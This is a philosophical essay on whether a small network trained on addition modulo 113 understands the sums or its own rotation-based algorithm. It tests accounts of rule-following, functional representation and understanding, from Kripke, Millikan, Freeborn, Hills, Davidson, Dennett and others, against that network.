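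Saul Kripke raised the best-known puzzle about telling following a rule from merely fitting it in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57, and you now work out that 68 + 57 is 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. Your past answers fit both rules. The sceptic says the right answer, given what you meant, is 5, and asks what fact about you shows otherwise.

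Kripke has two main objections to the reply that you were disposed to answer 125. The first is that your dispositions are finite, since some numbers are too long for you to add before you die. The second is that you are disposed to make mistakes. If your dispositions determined which rule you meant, no answer you were disposed to give could be a mistake.

The objection from finiteness has little force against the network. If 55 + 71 wasn't among the training pairs, someone could define a quus-like rule that agrees with addition on all of those pairs but gives 5 for 55 + 71. But the full table has only 12,769 entries, so a researcher can run them all and see that the network gives 13.

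The objection about mistakes remains. Suppose the network had given 5 instead. We could say that it was adding and made a mistake, or that it was correctly following the quus-like rule. We couldn't tell which from its outputs alone. Kripke thought that a machine's mechanism couldn't settle the matter either, because real machines break down, and what counts as a breakdown depends on the program the designer intended. We can ask a calculator's designer which program they intended. People chose the network's task, but nobody designed its rotation mechanism.

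Looking inside a network still has some value, because it can reveal a mechanism that the network's answers don't show. Late in the circuit formation phase, Nanda and colleagues' network already had most of its rotation mechanism but still got the unseen sums wrong, because memorised material interfered. That material was as much a part of the network as the rotations were. To call the rotations the rule and the memorised material interference, and so to say that the network was trying to add and failing, we need a reason beyond knowing which answer we wanted.

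### Standards that come from training

Function-based theories of representation offer such a reason. The philosopher Ruth Millikan developed the most influential one in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise, but only pumping is its function, because that is what helped earlier hearts get passed on. A heart that stops pumping still has that function but fails to perform it. In the same way, an animal's internal state can misrepresent something if its function is to correspond to the world in a certain way but it doesn't.

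In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière apply this approach to language models. They argue that a model's internal states can be about things in the world if they carry information about those things and training selected them for doing so. The approach also applies to the small network. Under weight decay, the rotation mechanism survives only because training keeps restoring it for its effect on the answers, and its function is whatever effect explains that survival.

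This provides a standard for judging mistakes, but we still need to know how far it extends. Training rewarded correct answers only on the training pairs, so the mechanism's function could be to add or just to give the right answers on those pairs. Millikan's reply to Kripke, in a 1990 paper about hoverflies, suggests a way to decide. Male hoverflies chase females by following a simple rule about how far to turn. One can add a strange clause to this rule without changing what it prescribes for any chase that ever took place, but the clause plays no part in explaining why past males succeeded.

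Likewise, the rotation mechanism lowered the loss because it computed the angle of a + b, and this explanation doesn't depend on which pairs were in the training set. The mechanism's function is therefore to add, including on sums that never came up in training. A purely memorised entry survived because it gave the right answer for one pair, so it has no function for any other.

Two networks might both answer 5 for 55 + 71, a pair neither saw in training. One has a nearly complete rotation mechanism, but leftover memorized examples interfere with it. The other has only memorized examples. Both answers are wrong by the researchers' standard, but on the function-based view, only the network with the rotation mechanism has a part that is failing to perform its function.

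One objection is that training isn't selection, because gradient descent adjusts a single network rather than choosing among competing copies. This seems answerable. In a similar network, He and colleagues showed that frequencies within each unit do compete, and that the best-placed one takes over. Nicholas Shea, in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), also holds that learning from feedback can give a state its function without reproduction.

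Another objection concerns the theory's reliance on history. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and assembling an exact duplicate of him from the matter there. The duplicate has no past, so on a strictly historical view its states have no functions and represent nothing. Similarly, a random-number generator could by chance produce all the trained network's weights. The resulting network would add in the same way and respond identically to every test, yet on this view nothing it did could count as a mistake. Some philosophers think this refutes the theory. Millikan accepts the consequence, which she can do because no such duplicate has ever been found. But accepting it means that a complete examination of the network's present workings wouldn't settle what its states represent.

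Jerry Fodor's objection is more serious for this case. A frog snaps at flies, but where frogs evolved, nearly every small dark moving thing was a fly. Selection would have favoured the same frog whether its internal state meant "fly" or "small dark moving thing", so it's hard to see how selection could have given the state one meaning rather than the other. We can at least find a small dark moving pellet that fits only the second meaning, but in modular addition some of the rival meanings fit exactly the same possible cases.

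Even if these objections have answers, the network's states could be subject to a standard of correctness without the network having a concept of correctness. Davidson thought a creature could acquire that concept only by communicating with others.

### Which symbol is one?

The network learns about its symbols only through the sums, and a short calculation shows that this limits what training could have selected its states to represent.

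Every symbol can be renamed by multiplying its label by m modulo 113, where m is any number from 1 to 112. Because 113 is prime, no two symbols get the same new name. Every entry in the table remains true, because if a + b = c, then ma + mb = m(a + b) = mc. These 112 renamings (counting m = 1, which changes nothing) are the only ones that use the numbers from 0 to 112 and keep the table correct. Any other number is 1 added to itself repeatedly, so once 1 has its new name, the table determines all the rest.

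| | Usual names | Multiplied by 2 | Multiplied by 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same sum | 55 + 71 = 13 | 110 + 29 = 26 | 92 + 90 = 69 |
| Usual name of the symbol now called 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Usual name of the symbol now called 1 | 1 | 57 | 105 |
| Key frequencies, in the same order | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 | 7, 39, 36, 21, 26 | 1, 54, 11, 3, 36 |

All three columns describe the same switches, training examples and weights. If the researchers had used the doubled names from the start and fed in the same patterns of switches, the training run would have been identical. So nothing in training marks any particular symbol as "one".

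The last row implies that even the frequencies in earlier descriptions of the network depend on how people name the symbols. Renaming the symbols can turn any key frequency into frequency 1, but the ratios between the frequencies do not change. For example, the frequency usually called 42 is three times the one usually called 14 under every renaming, if we count modulo 113 and ignore the direction of rotation.

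The order of the symbols on the network's circles doesn't determine a unit, because each of the five circles puts different symbols next to 0. The two neighbours of 0 are 8 and 105 at frequency 14, 42 and 71 at frequency 35, 11 and 102 at frequency 41, 35 and 78 at frequency 42, and 50 and 63 at frequency 52. The symbol 1 isn't next to 0 on any of them, and there is no reason to treat one circle's neighbours as the real ones.

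The symbols also can't stand for quantities, because quantities need an order and the table doesn't set one. Multiplying by 57 turns 55 into 84 and 56 into 28, which reverses their order but keeps every sum correct. As Power and colleagues' renaming result implies, the table doesn't even determine that the operation is addition. The symbol called 0 can be picked out because it is the only one that gives itself when combined with itself, but in the matching table for multiplication, the symbol with that property is called 1.

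Appealing to causal history doesn't help a defender of quantities who holds a function-based theory. The same training would have selected the same states if the researchers' program had used any of the other namings, so being about the number 55 made no difference to whether a state survived. The program did use ordinary whole numbers to produce the training answers, and perhaps the symbols inherited their meanings from it, as a child can use the name of someone she has never met. That may well give the outputs a meaning for us, as a calculator's display has one.

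The network represents its symbols by placing them around circles, but the angles are not what the symbols mean. A map can likewise use blue ink for water without being about ink. If 0 is at zero degrees on each of the five key circles, the symbol 55 is at about 293, 13, 344, 159 and 112 degrees. No single one of those angles is the meaning of 55. All five positions reflect the symbol's place in the cycle relative to the others, which is what the network needs to get the sums right.

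So the network's states can represent at most a cyclic structure of 113 places, with a way of combining any two to reach a third and one place that leaves every other unchanged. This claim has content because the training examples fix which symbol is the answer to each pair, and a network with a different cycle would get most of the sums wrong. If we were free to choose the relation, any 113 objects could form a cycle and the claim would be nearly empty, as the mathematician Max Newman pointed out about claims of this kind in a 1928 criticism of Bertrand Russell.

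The limit comes from the task, not from neural networks in general. If each output symbol also moved a dial, and training rewarded the network for moving it the right number of notches, one symbol would differ from the rest because it moved the dial exactly one notch.

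## Testing the network against accounts of understanding

The network's states can stand for places in a cycle of 113, and its rotation mechanism produces the answers. Philosophers disagree about what understanding requires, and so about whether this is enough. The network would count as understanding the sums under several of their accounts, but it is much harder to find one under which it would count as understanding its own algorithm.

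### System, target and relation

Chen and colleagues recommend five steps for judging a claim about machine understanding. The first two are to specify the system and the target. The third is to say which relation between them would count as understanding. The fourth is to check that the evidence bears on that relation, and to narrow the claim if it doesn't. The last is to reach a verdict.

They distinguish four levels of system. A base system is a type of design, such as the transformer, and a trained system is one instance of it with fixed weights. An embedded system can also use tools or other resources while it runs. A distributed system combines several parts, which may include people. The network here is a trained system. Together with Nanda and colleagues, it would form a distributed system that does understand the algorithm, but only because the researchers do.

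The two main families of accounts of the understanding relation are model-based and ability-based. On model-based accounts, a system understands something because of something inside it, such as a representation that preserves the target's structure, while on ability-based accounts it understands because of what it can do. Either kind can add a requirement about history (the system must have acquired its model or ability through suitable contact with the target) or about conscious experience, which the next section covers.

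The choice matters more for modular addition than for Chen and colleagues' example of falling objects. There, a program that only looks up stored observations fails when given a new time of fall, because it has no entry for that time. A complete table of modular sums has no missing entries, so it answers all 12,769 questions correctly, as the network does. An ability-based account that covers only these sums must therefore give the two the same rating. To rate the network higher, one must either look inside it or require abilities beyond giving sums.

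Model-based accounts have a different weakness, because a system could contain the right structure without using it. Chen and colleagues imagine someone whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who commonly misapplies it. We might hesitate to say that this person understands the law. This objection does not apply to the network, because it stops answering correctly when researchers remove the rotation mechanism.

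### Understanding the sums and understanding the algorithm

A system can understand something through a process it doesn't understand. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, David Freeborn gives the example of a physicist catching a ball. Her brain must contain some model of how balls move, even though she doesn't solve Newton's equations while the ball is in the air. Freeborn calls this tacit understanding, meaning understanding that someone can't put into explicit symbols. The physicist tacitly understands the ball's motion, but she could be completely wrong about how her brain models it and still catch the ball.

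Another of his examples, the dance of the honeybee, resembles the network even more closely. A bee that has found food encodes the food's direction and distance in a dance. Other bees watch several dances, in effect average the directions, and fly to the right place, although no bee can do trigonometry.

*Beyond World Models* (2025) uses an example from Douglas Hofstadter to distinguish tracking a process from understanding it. Someone arranges a network of dominoes so that, once the first one falls, the rest test whether 641 is prime. A certain domino will fall only if the test finds a divisor. It stays standing, which can be explained either by the fact that the domino before it never fell or by the fact that 641 is prime. An observer who tracked every domino could give the first explanation, and predict the whole process, without having heard of prime numbers.

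The dominoes carry out the test but have neither explanation. We can give the same two kinds of explanation for the network's answer to 55 + 71, and these too are ours rather than the network's. We can say that it answered 13 because certain units were active, or because 55 places and 71 places add up to one full turn plus 13 places.

To understand its algorithm even tacitly, the network would need some state that tracks a fact about the algorithm, for instance that it uses five frequencies. Nanda and colleagues found evidence against such a state when they removed all the units' activity except the part that carries the angle of the sum, and the network did slightly better. If anything else in the units' activity represented the algorithm, the answers didn't depend on it. The network also has no way to detect a change in its own method. If a researcher removed frequency 52, the computations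 at the other four frequencies would continue unchanged.

The network's weights determine its algorithm, just as the arrangement of the dominoes determines their test. If determining an algorithm were enough to represent it, and so to understand it, every system would understand whatever algorithm it runs, and the question would no longer be interesting.

### An internal model that makes predictions

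Freeborn wants an account of understanding that could apply to machines as well as people, so he leaves out anything specifically human. A system understands a property of its target, on his account, to the extent that it meets four requirements:

- part of the system works as an adequate model of some aspect of the target
- the model tracks the property without memorising it
- stable links, which he calls bridge principles, connect the model to the target
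- the system can use the model to derive facts about the property, at least approximately

In modular addition, the bridge principles include the rules that assign each number to a switch and take the highest score as the answer. They count as part of the system only if people fix them in advance and they run automatically as part of its normal work. This requirement stops an observer from reading success into a system afterwards. It also means that the Fourier analysis of the network adds nothing to the network's own understanding, because the network doesn't perform that analysis.

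Freeborn suggests two checks for memorising. The first is to change something that shouldn't matter and see whether the prediction stays the same. Changing 55 + 71 to 56 + 70, for example, should leave the answer at 13. A complete table would pass this check too, so the second check is important. It asks whether the system has compressed the data, in the sense that

L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D).

L(D) is the length of a plain list of the data, L(H) is the length of a hypothesis about it, and L(D | H) is the length of whatever the hypothesis leaves unexplained.

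The network takes up more storage than the table. The weights into and out of its 512 units alone number 131,072, about ten times the number of sums. The compression comes only from describing the regular pattern in those weights, as with Dennett's real patterns.

For his own experiment, Freeborn trained a transformer with two layers instead of one on addition modulo 113, using 60% of the pairs for training. The network grokked, and its accuracy on the other pairs became nearly perfect. He then took the trained network's scores for each possible answer across all 12,769 pairs and measured how strongly they varied at each combination of a frequency in a and a frequency in b. The variation was concentrated in a small set of combinations. He considers this strong evidence that the network had acquired a model of modular addition.

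A lookup table could produce a similar picture. Any scores that depend only on a + b use only the combinations in which both frequencies are equal, which are 113 of the 12,769. A complete table that scores the right answer 1 and the others 0 therefore uses only those combinations. Even a table of the training pairs alone, with zeros everywhere else, would show them about 15 times as strongly as the rest. Success on unseen pairs, which Freeborn's network had, distinguishes a network from the partial table. Using only a few of the 113 combinations, as the network of Nanda and colleagues did, distinguishes it from both tables, which use them all.

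Freeborn concludes that the network has structural understanding, because its internal organisation preserves the structure of the rule and it gives right answers for the right kind of reason. He adds that the encoding of the numbers, the fixed modulus and the rule for reading the output contribute a lot to this. The property he has in mind is which answer is correct for each pair of numbers, so his conclusion concerns the sums and the rule behind them. It does not support the claim that the network understands its algorithm.

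In another of Freeborn's examples, the conclusion depends on what counts as part of the system. He trained a network on numbers attached to points in space, where the points with the value zero form the surface of a doughnut. The points where the network's output was zero also formed a surface with exactly one hole, and Freeborn concludes that the system understands this fact. But a separate program had to extract the surface and work out the number of holes. One of his notes describes the extraction as the investigator's tool, while the next treats it as part of the system. If it is only a tool, the system never derives the number of holes and fails the fourth requirement. Modular addition mostly avoids this problem because the only step after the network's computation is picking the highest score.

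### Why this case is unusually tidy

Freeborn doesn't think most trained networks are like this one. His "fractured understanding hypothesis" is that deep learning systems often acquire real understanding, but in pieces. A typical network has many methods that each work in a limited range. Some depend on cues that hold only in the training data. The network's internal variables also often don't match the natural variables of the target.

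He gives three reasons to expect this. A flexible network has room for patchwork solutions, gradient descent tends to reach them before a unified one, and once the loss is low there is little pressure to reorganise. Modular addition is an exception because weight decay supplies that pressure and the task has a simple regularity to find.

Freeborn describes the difference with a term from the philosopher Ioannis Votsis, who calls a theory "monstrous" if its parts do not support one another. A network that has only memorised its examples is monstrous in this sense, because its success on 55 + 71 gives us no reason to expect success on 2 + 3. After grokking, the same mechanism produces both answers, so success on one is evidence about the other.

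None of the finished network's five circles puts 1 next to 0, but this is not evidence that the network is fractured or that its variables are badly matched to arithmetic. The possible renamings of the symbols show that our counting order is no more natural to the task than the order on any of the circles.

### The claim of principled understanding

Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz make a stronger claim in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. They treat understanding as seeing connections and divide it into three tiers. Conceptual understanding connects the different appearances of one thing, such as descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages. State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts. Principled understanding connects many facts through a rule, so they don't have to be remembered separately.

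Beckmann and Queloz count a general procedure as principled understanding only if it embodies a principle that connects facts. Language models contain circuits called induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that the word that followed it then will follow it again. This works for any words, but they say it falls short because it embodies no such principle. Their main example of a circuit that does is the one for modular addition. They argue that it "functionally satisfies" the main conditions that philosophers place on explanatory understanding, though some of these conditions fit the circuit much better than others.

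The network fits the unification account best. One mechanism covers 12,769 facts, and it handles those left out of training in the same way as the rest. The compression account is also defensible, given the qualification about storage. Beckmann and Queloz cite DeMoss and colleagues (2024), who found that measures of a network's complexity fall as it groks.

The truth condition is harder to apply. Beckmann and Queloz say that the circuit relies on trigonometric identities, which are true. That description fits a clock network, but a pizza network also relies on an approximation when it doubles the angle. Philosophers disagree about whether understanding can rest on useful inaccuracies of this kind, such as the frictionless planes of physics. On a strict view, a clock network might meet the condition while a pizza network fails it, even if both answer every sum correctly.

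The case for justification is the weakest. It rests on the claims that the mechanism has wide scope, that the network uses it consistently, and that weight decay reflects a pursuit of simplicity. But researchers added weight decay to the training procedure. The trained network, with its weights fixed, isn't pursuing simplicity or anything else when it adds. It is reliable, and some philosophers, though not all, accept reliability as a kind of justification.

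Many accounts of understanding also require grasp, a relation that goes beyond having correct information. Beckmann and Queloz say that the circuit gives the network the inferential capacities that go with grasping, and they cite the network's success on unseen sums as evidence.

A pocket calculator is a problem for every account on the list, because it uses true rules, covers a vast number of sums with one compact circuit, and consistently gets new ones right. If the network understands addition for these reasons, the calculator seems to understand it too. The natural reply is that the network discovered its principle, while engineers supplied the calculator's.

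But discovery is part of the network's history and may leave no trace in its weights. Gromov wrote down weights that add using waves, and training a network of the same design produced weights of the same kind. If only the trained network understands, then understanding depends on having the right history, which none of the listed conditions requires. Freeborn intends his account to be thin, so he could more easily accept that a calculator has some understanding of sums. His positive verdict on the network would then mean less than it first seems to.

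Tamir and Shech (2023), in *Machine Understanding and Deep Learning Representation*, are more cautious. They treat robust and reliable performance, relevant information and well-structured representation as indicators of understanding. There is a good case that the network has all three within its narrow task. Yet they deny that the estimates of modern neural networks are the mental activity of a minded agent. Their indicators can be used to compare the network with something that understands, but not to establish that anyone in this case understands.

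### Six abilities that show grasp

Alison Hills offers a much more detailed test of grasp in "Understanding Why" (2016). She holds that to understand why p is true, someone must correctly believe that q explains p and must also have six abilities. Beisbart's *Digging deeper with deep learning?* sets out these abilities. For the network, p can be the fact that 55 + 71 gives 13, and q can be the explanation that moving 55 places and then 71 places round a ring of 113 makes one full turn plus 13 places.

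| Ability | Does the network have it? |
|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation of p | No. It takes in two numbers and an equals sign |
| Explain p in one's own words | No. It puts out 113 scores |
| Conclude p from q | In part. It gets from the positions of 55 and 71 to 13, but nobody can give it q as a premise |
| Conclude a similar fact from a similar explanation | Yes for other sums, no for other rings |
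| Supply q when given p | No |
| Supply the explanation of a similar fact | No |

The claim that the network grasps its principle depends on the third and fourth abilities, and the fourth should be split in two. The network can handle a change in the numbers being added, such as from 55 + 71 to 55 + 72. But the explanation also involves the size of the ring. Someone who grasps it can say that 55 + 71 would have been 26 on a ring of 100 places, while the network can't take the size of the ring into account. Many philosophers think that answering questions about how things would have been different is central to understanding, so this is a serious gap.

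Hills also requires a belief, and the network probably has none.

Defenders can reply that most of the failures concern language. An animal or a very young child couldn't follow or give an explanation either, and we may still want to say that it understands something. Freeborn acknowledges that his account leaves out features that Hills's includes. The reply is a fair defence of tacit understanding of the sums, but it doesn't account for the failure with rings of other sizes, because handling those doesn't require language. This network lacks an input for the modulus, which another network could have.

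Those who think the network understands its algorithm might also say that it fails because the inputs and outputs people chose for it don't let it show what it understands. Someone who can't speak may still understand a great deal. But we usually have other evidence about such a person, from what she does or writes. In the network, researchers have found a procedure for getting answers, but no stored explanation that it simply has no way to express.

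### Intelligibility and acceptance

Henk de Regt's account of scientific understanding (2017) includes a condition that depends less on words. As Beisbart summarises it, understanding a phenomenon requires an explanation based on an intelligible theory, and a theory is intelligible to people who can draw conclusions from it without exact calculation.

In modular addition, this would mean having enough of a feel for the ring to see that adding 112 is the same as going back one place. Someone who sees this knows that 55 + 112 is 54 without working out 167 − 113. The network also gets 54, but it performs the same operations for this sum as for any other, and nothing suggests that it takes the shortcut.

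De Regt's condition concerns seeing roughly what a theory implies before working it out, and the network has no separate stage at which it could do that. A defender might reply that moving points round circles is already closer to picturing the ring than to doing column addition. Freeborn takes some encouragement from de Regt here, because manipulating a model without exact calculation is a non-symbolic kind of understanding. The network's arithmetic is also inexact, since it matches the angle-addition identity only approximately, but this low precision isn't the ability de Regt describes.

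Beisbart's own question is whether scientists who use networks as tools, relying on their predictions, thereby understand what the networks predict. He requires an explanation that is at least broadly correct, which the scientist must accept with some justification and be able to reason with. His main objection is that scientists typically don't know whether a network contains an explanation, so they can't commit themselves to it or use it. Nanda and colleagues largely removed that obstacle by finding out what their network was doing.

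Applying Beisbart's conditions to the network itself goes beyond his own question, but the network would have trouble meeting the condition of acceptance. Beisbart doesn't insist on full belief, so a defender could argue that the network accepts its method by relying on it for every answer. But accepting something normally involves being able to reject it. The rotation mechanism did replace the memorised answers during training, but gradient descent and weight decay caused that change. The trained network has no way to doubt its method or compare it with another.

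### What mathematicians want from understanding

In *Mathematical Understanding*, Avigad (2026) thinks that a theory of mathematical understanding should be about the abilities that make mathematical reasoning possible, whether students, symbolic programs, neural networks or whole communities have them. Being made of weights therefore doesn't disqualify a network, but the abilities that interest him go well beyond getting right answers.

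One of his examples concerns sums of two squares. The number 5 is 2² + 1² and 13 is 3² + 2². Their product, 65, is also a sum of two squares, 7² + 4². This always happens, and multiplying out the brackets proves it:

(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)².

Each step is simple, but Avigad says this proof leaves the result mysterious. Another proof uses complex numbers, defining the norm of a + bi as a² + b² and showing that the norm of a product is the product of the norms. The result then follows in one line and is part of a larger theory about number systems and their symmetries. Both proofs establish the theorem, but the second provides more of what mathematicians call understanding.

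This example happens to fit the clock algorithm closely. If a and b are the cosine and sine of one angle, and c and d those of another, then ac − bd and ad + bc are the two quantities the algorithm computes. The squares of the coordinates of a point on a circle of radius 1 add up to 1, so the theorem guarantees that combining two such points gives a third point on the same circle. For 55 + 71, the coordinates are 0.75 and 0.66, and their squares add up to about 1.

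An ideal clock network satisfies this theorem every time it adds, but it can't prove the theorem by either method or use it for anything else. A mathematician who knew only the first proof would understand more about why the algorithm works than the network does.

Avigad also quotes Henri Poincaré, who thought that most people want to know why the steps of a proof come in the order they do, as well as whether each step is correct. Yacin Hamami and Rebecca Morris develop this into the view that understanding a proof means seeing how it carries out a rational plan and being able to reconstruct how someone could have arrived at it. By analogy, understanding an algorithm would include seeing what each step is for. The network forms products before it scores the candidates because its layers come in that order. The method emerged during training through competition between waves, and there was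 no plan for the network to reconstruct.

Avigad discusses Liping Ma's study of American and Chinese teachers, which distinguishes procedural from conceptual understanding. A pupil who can do long division but can't say why it works has procedural understanding. The best case for the network is that it has something similar, although the pupil can usually also recognise when a problem calls for division.

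### Subtraction, a missing number and another modulus

Asking for more varied abilities is one way to make the test harder. Chen and colleagues observe that AI researchers often test systems on cases outside their training data, and treat failure on those cases as a failure of understanding. The unseen pairs in the experiments of Freeborn and of Nanda and colleagues are a weaker test, because they are random entries from the same table as the training pairs.

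A harder test would include 55 − 71, the number that gives 13 when added to 55, and 55 + 71 with a modulus of 97. Someone who understood the rule could work out that the answers are 97, 71 and 29. The trained network can't receive these questions, because its input has no minus sign, no blank for an unknown number and no place for the modulus, so its failure to answer them is poor evidence about what it has learned.

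A short program could use the network for two of the three tasks by replacing one number with its negative before passing it on. Subtracting 71 is the same as adding 42, because 71 + 42 = 113, so 55 − 71 becomes 55 + 42 = 97. Finding the missing number means computing 13 − 55, which becomes 13 + 58 = 71.

In an ideal clock network, the change would be even smaller. Reversing an angle changes the sign of its sine but not its cosine, so changing the signs of the five sines for the second number should make the network subtract. This prediction follows from the algorithm and isn't a reported result. If it held, it would further support the rotation account, but it wouldn't show that the network understands subtraction, because the experimenter would have supplied the idea that subtracting means turning the other way.

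The short program raises the same question of credit. Freeborn's rules might count it as part of the system, as long as it was fixed and ran automatically. But he also mentions a stronger requirement that such routines form a single competence with the learned part. Without that requirement, a system could get credit for understanding that came from whoever wrote the routines.

A new modulus is a bigger change. The network's weights for every symbol and every answer fit steps of 1/113 of a turn, so with a modulus of 97 it would still reduce 126 to 13 instead of 29. A person could adapt the method by dividing the circle into 97 steps, but the network would need new weights.

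Retraining is another test, because a network that understood addition might learn subtraction faster. But faster learning can also come from spare units, as it largely did in the networks of Sager and colleagues. A fair test would compare two networks with the same number of spare units, one trained on addition and the other on an unrelated task, and would check whether the first kept its circles when it learned to subtract.

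Beckmann and Queloz accept part of this limitation. They call the network's understanding "crystallized" because it forms during training and then stays fixed. A system with "fluid" understanding could find and apply a new principle when given a new kind of problem. They maintain that the crystallized kind is still understanding. That is reasonable on a thin account of understanding, but it makes the comparison with a calculator harder to avoid, since a calculator's principle is fixed too.

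### Verdicts by account and target

The verdicts on the sums and the rule listed for Freeborn and for Beckmann and Queloz are ones they gave themselves. All the other entries come from applying an account to the network. Trigonometry as a whole has no column because nothing in the network involves triangles, or any angles beyond those it needs for 113 places.

| Account | The sums and the rule behind them | The algorithm itself |
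|---|---|---|
| Model-based accounts, as Chen and colleagues describe them | Yes, if a cyclic structure that produces the answers is enough | No, since no known state represents it |
| Ability-based accounts, as Chen and colleagues describe them | Yes for the sums, as for a complete table; doubtful for the rule | No |
| Freeborn | Yes, structural understanding | Not part of his claim; his requirements appear unmet |
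| Beckmann and Queloz | Yes, principled understanding | Not argued separately; the circuit carries it out |
| Tamir and Shech | All three indicators present, but no minded agent | No indicators |
| Hills | No; one ability in part and another for other sums only | No |
| De Regt | Probably not, for lack of inference without calculation | No |
| Beisbart's conditions, applied to the network | Correct and reliable, but acceptance is doubtful | No |
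| Avigad | Something like procedural understanding | No |

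## Deciding whether language, other minds or consciousness are required

Some philosophers would reject even the favourable verdicts on the network, because they think understanding requires something that no arrangement of weights can supply. This might be communication with other thinkers, the causal powers of a brain, or conscious experience. If any of these is necessary, learning more about the rotation mechanism won't help show that the network understands its algorithm.

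### Davidson on belief and surprise

Donald Davidson argued in "Thought and Talk" (1975) and "Rational Animals" (1982) that a creature without language has no thoughts. A system that can't think that 55 + 71 is 13 presumably can't understand it either. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To think anything, a creature must have beliefs.
2. To have beliefs, it must have the concept of belief, which includes the idea that a belief can be mistaken.
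3. Only a creature that communicates with others in a language can have that concept.
4. So only such a creature can think.

Davidson supports the second premise with an example about surprise. If you believe there is a coin in your pocket and then find the pocket empty, your surprise involves noticing a contrast between what you believed and how things are. A loud noise can startle an animal without the animal noticing any such contrast. Davidson holds that nothing can have beliefs unless it is sometimes surprised in the way you are by the empty pocket.

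Davidson supported the third premise with an analogy. Someone bolted to the ground can tell the direction of a distant object but not how far away it is, because that takes a second viewpoint. Similarly, when two creatures respond to the same object and to each other's responses, they can disagree about the object, and one of them can be wrong. He called this triangulation. He admitted he couldn't show that this is the only way to acquire the concept of objective truth, but he had no idea how else anyone could.

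The trained network fails this test because it never compares its answer with the right one. The training procedure made that comparison when it computed the loss, but the network never received the loss as an input. The loss was only used to change the weights, which are now fixed.

The strongest argument that understanding requires interpretive frameworks is that frameworks such as trigonometry give people a shared way to state, dispute and correct claims. Researchers could argue over whether a network really used the clock algorithm because they could all say what would count as being wrong. The network has no way to question whether its circles are the right ones.

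Letting two such networks exchange sums would probably not help. In *Externalisms*, Davidson complains that Kripke discusses rule-following almost entirely through mathematical examples, and so can't connect the contents of thoughts with the circumstances in which people speak. These networks would exchange only modular sums, and would have no shared surroundings to relate them to.

### Infants, apes and the concept of a concept

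Some of the best evidence against Davidson comes from infants. In a 1992 experiment, the psychologist Karen Wynn showed five-month-olds a doll, hid it behind a screen, and added a second doll as they watched. When the screen dropped, the infants looked longer if there was only one doll than if there were two. Davidson couldn't explain this by saying they were merely startled, because one doll isn't startling in itself. Their reaction must depend on what they expected. They seem to have had an expectation about a sum before they had any language, although this doesn't show that they had the concept of a mistake.

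In a well-known test, a character puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and someone moves it to a box. Asked where she will look for it when she returns, most three-year-olds say the box. Children usually start giving the right answer, the basket, at around four or five. If having beliefs requires understanding that beliefs can be false, and failing this test shows that three-year-olds don't understand this, then children who already talk quite well have no beliefs, which is hard to accept.

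Later experiments, which recorded where infants and apes looked, suggested that both can anticipate what someone with a false belief will do, but other researchers have failed to reproduce some of the infant results. Davidson's argument has a problem either way. If young children lack the concept of false belief, then having beliefs doesn't require that concept. If infants and apes have the concept, then it doesn't require language.

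Davidson's defenders can reply that he had a less demanding concept in mind. Adina Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, argues that his argument is unsound on each of several readings of "concept of belief". The premises are all true only if the phrase changes meaning between them, and then the conclusion doesn't follow. The demanding reading makes it plausible that the concept requires language, but not that belief requires the concept. On a thinner reading, a creature need only register that things are not as it took them to be. That makes it plausible that belief requires the concept, but not that the concept requires language. Roskies also points out that triangulation doesn't require the demanding concept.

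Davidson's argument raises the more general question of whether having any concept requires having the concept of a concept. If it does, nobody can acquire concepts one at a time, because the first would already require another. Davidson accepted something like this and said that we have no good vocabulary for describing a mind halfway to thought.

Animals suggest that there is a halfway stage. A blue jay that has been sick after eating a monarch butterfly will avoid monarchs and harmless insects that look like them. The jay sorts insects into kinds and can sort them wrongly, but it need not know that it is sorting. Davidson would call this discrimination and reserve "concept" for creatures that know they can misclassify things. That may be a reasonable use of the word, but it leaves open whether such discrimination can be a modest form of understanding.

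These replies support attributing understanding to infants and jays more than to the network. An infant reacts when an expectation fails, and a jay changes its behaviour after a bad meal. The trained network does neither, so it would not qualify as understanding its algorithm even if the only requirement were some sensitivity to its own errors.

Montminy, in *Triangulation, Objectivity and the Ambiguity Problem*, argues that Davidson's reasons show at most that a thinker must be capable of triangulation, not that it must have taken part in it. If past communication is necessary, two networks with identical weights could differ in whether they think, and examining their internals wouldn't show which one does. If the capacity is enough, researchers can test for it, though they already know that a network that receives only pairs of symbols lacks it, because such a network can't respond to another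 creature's responses to a shared object.

### Competence without comprehension

Daniel Dennett thought that ability comes before understanding. *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"* (Dennett, 2009) takes its title from a critic who wrote in 1868 that, on Darwin's theory, making a perfect and beautiful machine doesn't require knowing how to make it. The critic thought this was absurd, but Dennett thought it was true, and that Alan Turing had discovered something similar about arithmetic.

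Before electronic computers, "computer" was the title of a job that required understanding mathematics. Dennett says Turing realised that this work could be divided into mechanical steps that needed no understanding. Dennett calls the result "competence without comprehension". In a talk for Big Think, he adds that comprehension is an effect of having many competences, though people wrongly treat it as the source of competence.

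One can reconstruct the reasoning like this:

1. A brain consists of parts, such as neurons, that understand nothing.
2. People understand things, and what they have beyond those parts is the abilities that the parts jointly produce.
3. So understanding consists of abilities whose parts need no understanding, and it can be present to a greater or lesser degree.

Most of the dispute is about the second premise, because someone could say that neurons also produce consciousness or have biological powers that a list of abilities leaves out.

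Dennett distinguished several grades of creature. Darwinian creatures have fixed responses, Skinnerian creatures learn from rewards, and Popperian creatures imagine actions before taking them. Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, also use thinking tools that others have made, such as words and arithmetic.

Once its weights are fixed, the network resembles a Darwinian creature. During training, the network and the training procedure together were closer to a Skinnerian one. Trigonometry is a thinking tool, so the researchers who used it to analyse the network were acting as Gregorian creatures. On this view, an interpretive framework increases comprehension through what it lets its users do. For example, Gromov could write down working weights from a formula, which no trained network can do.

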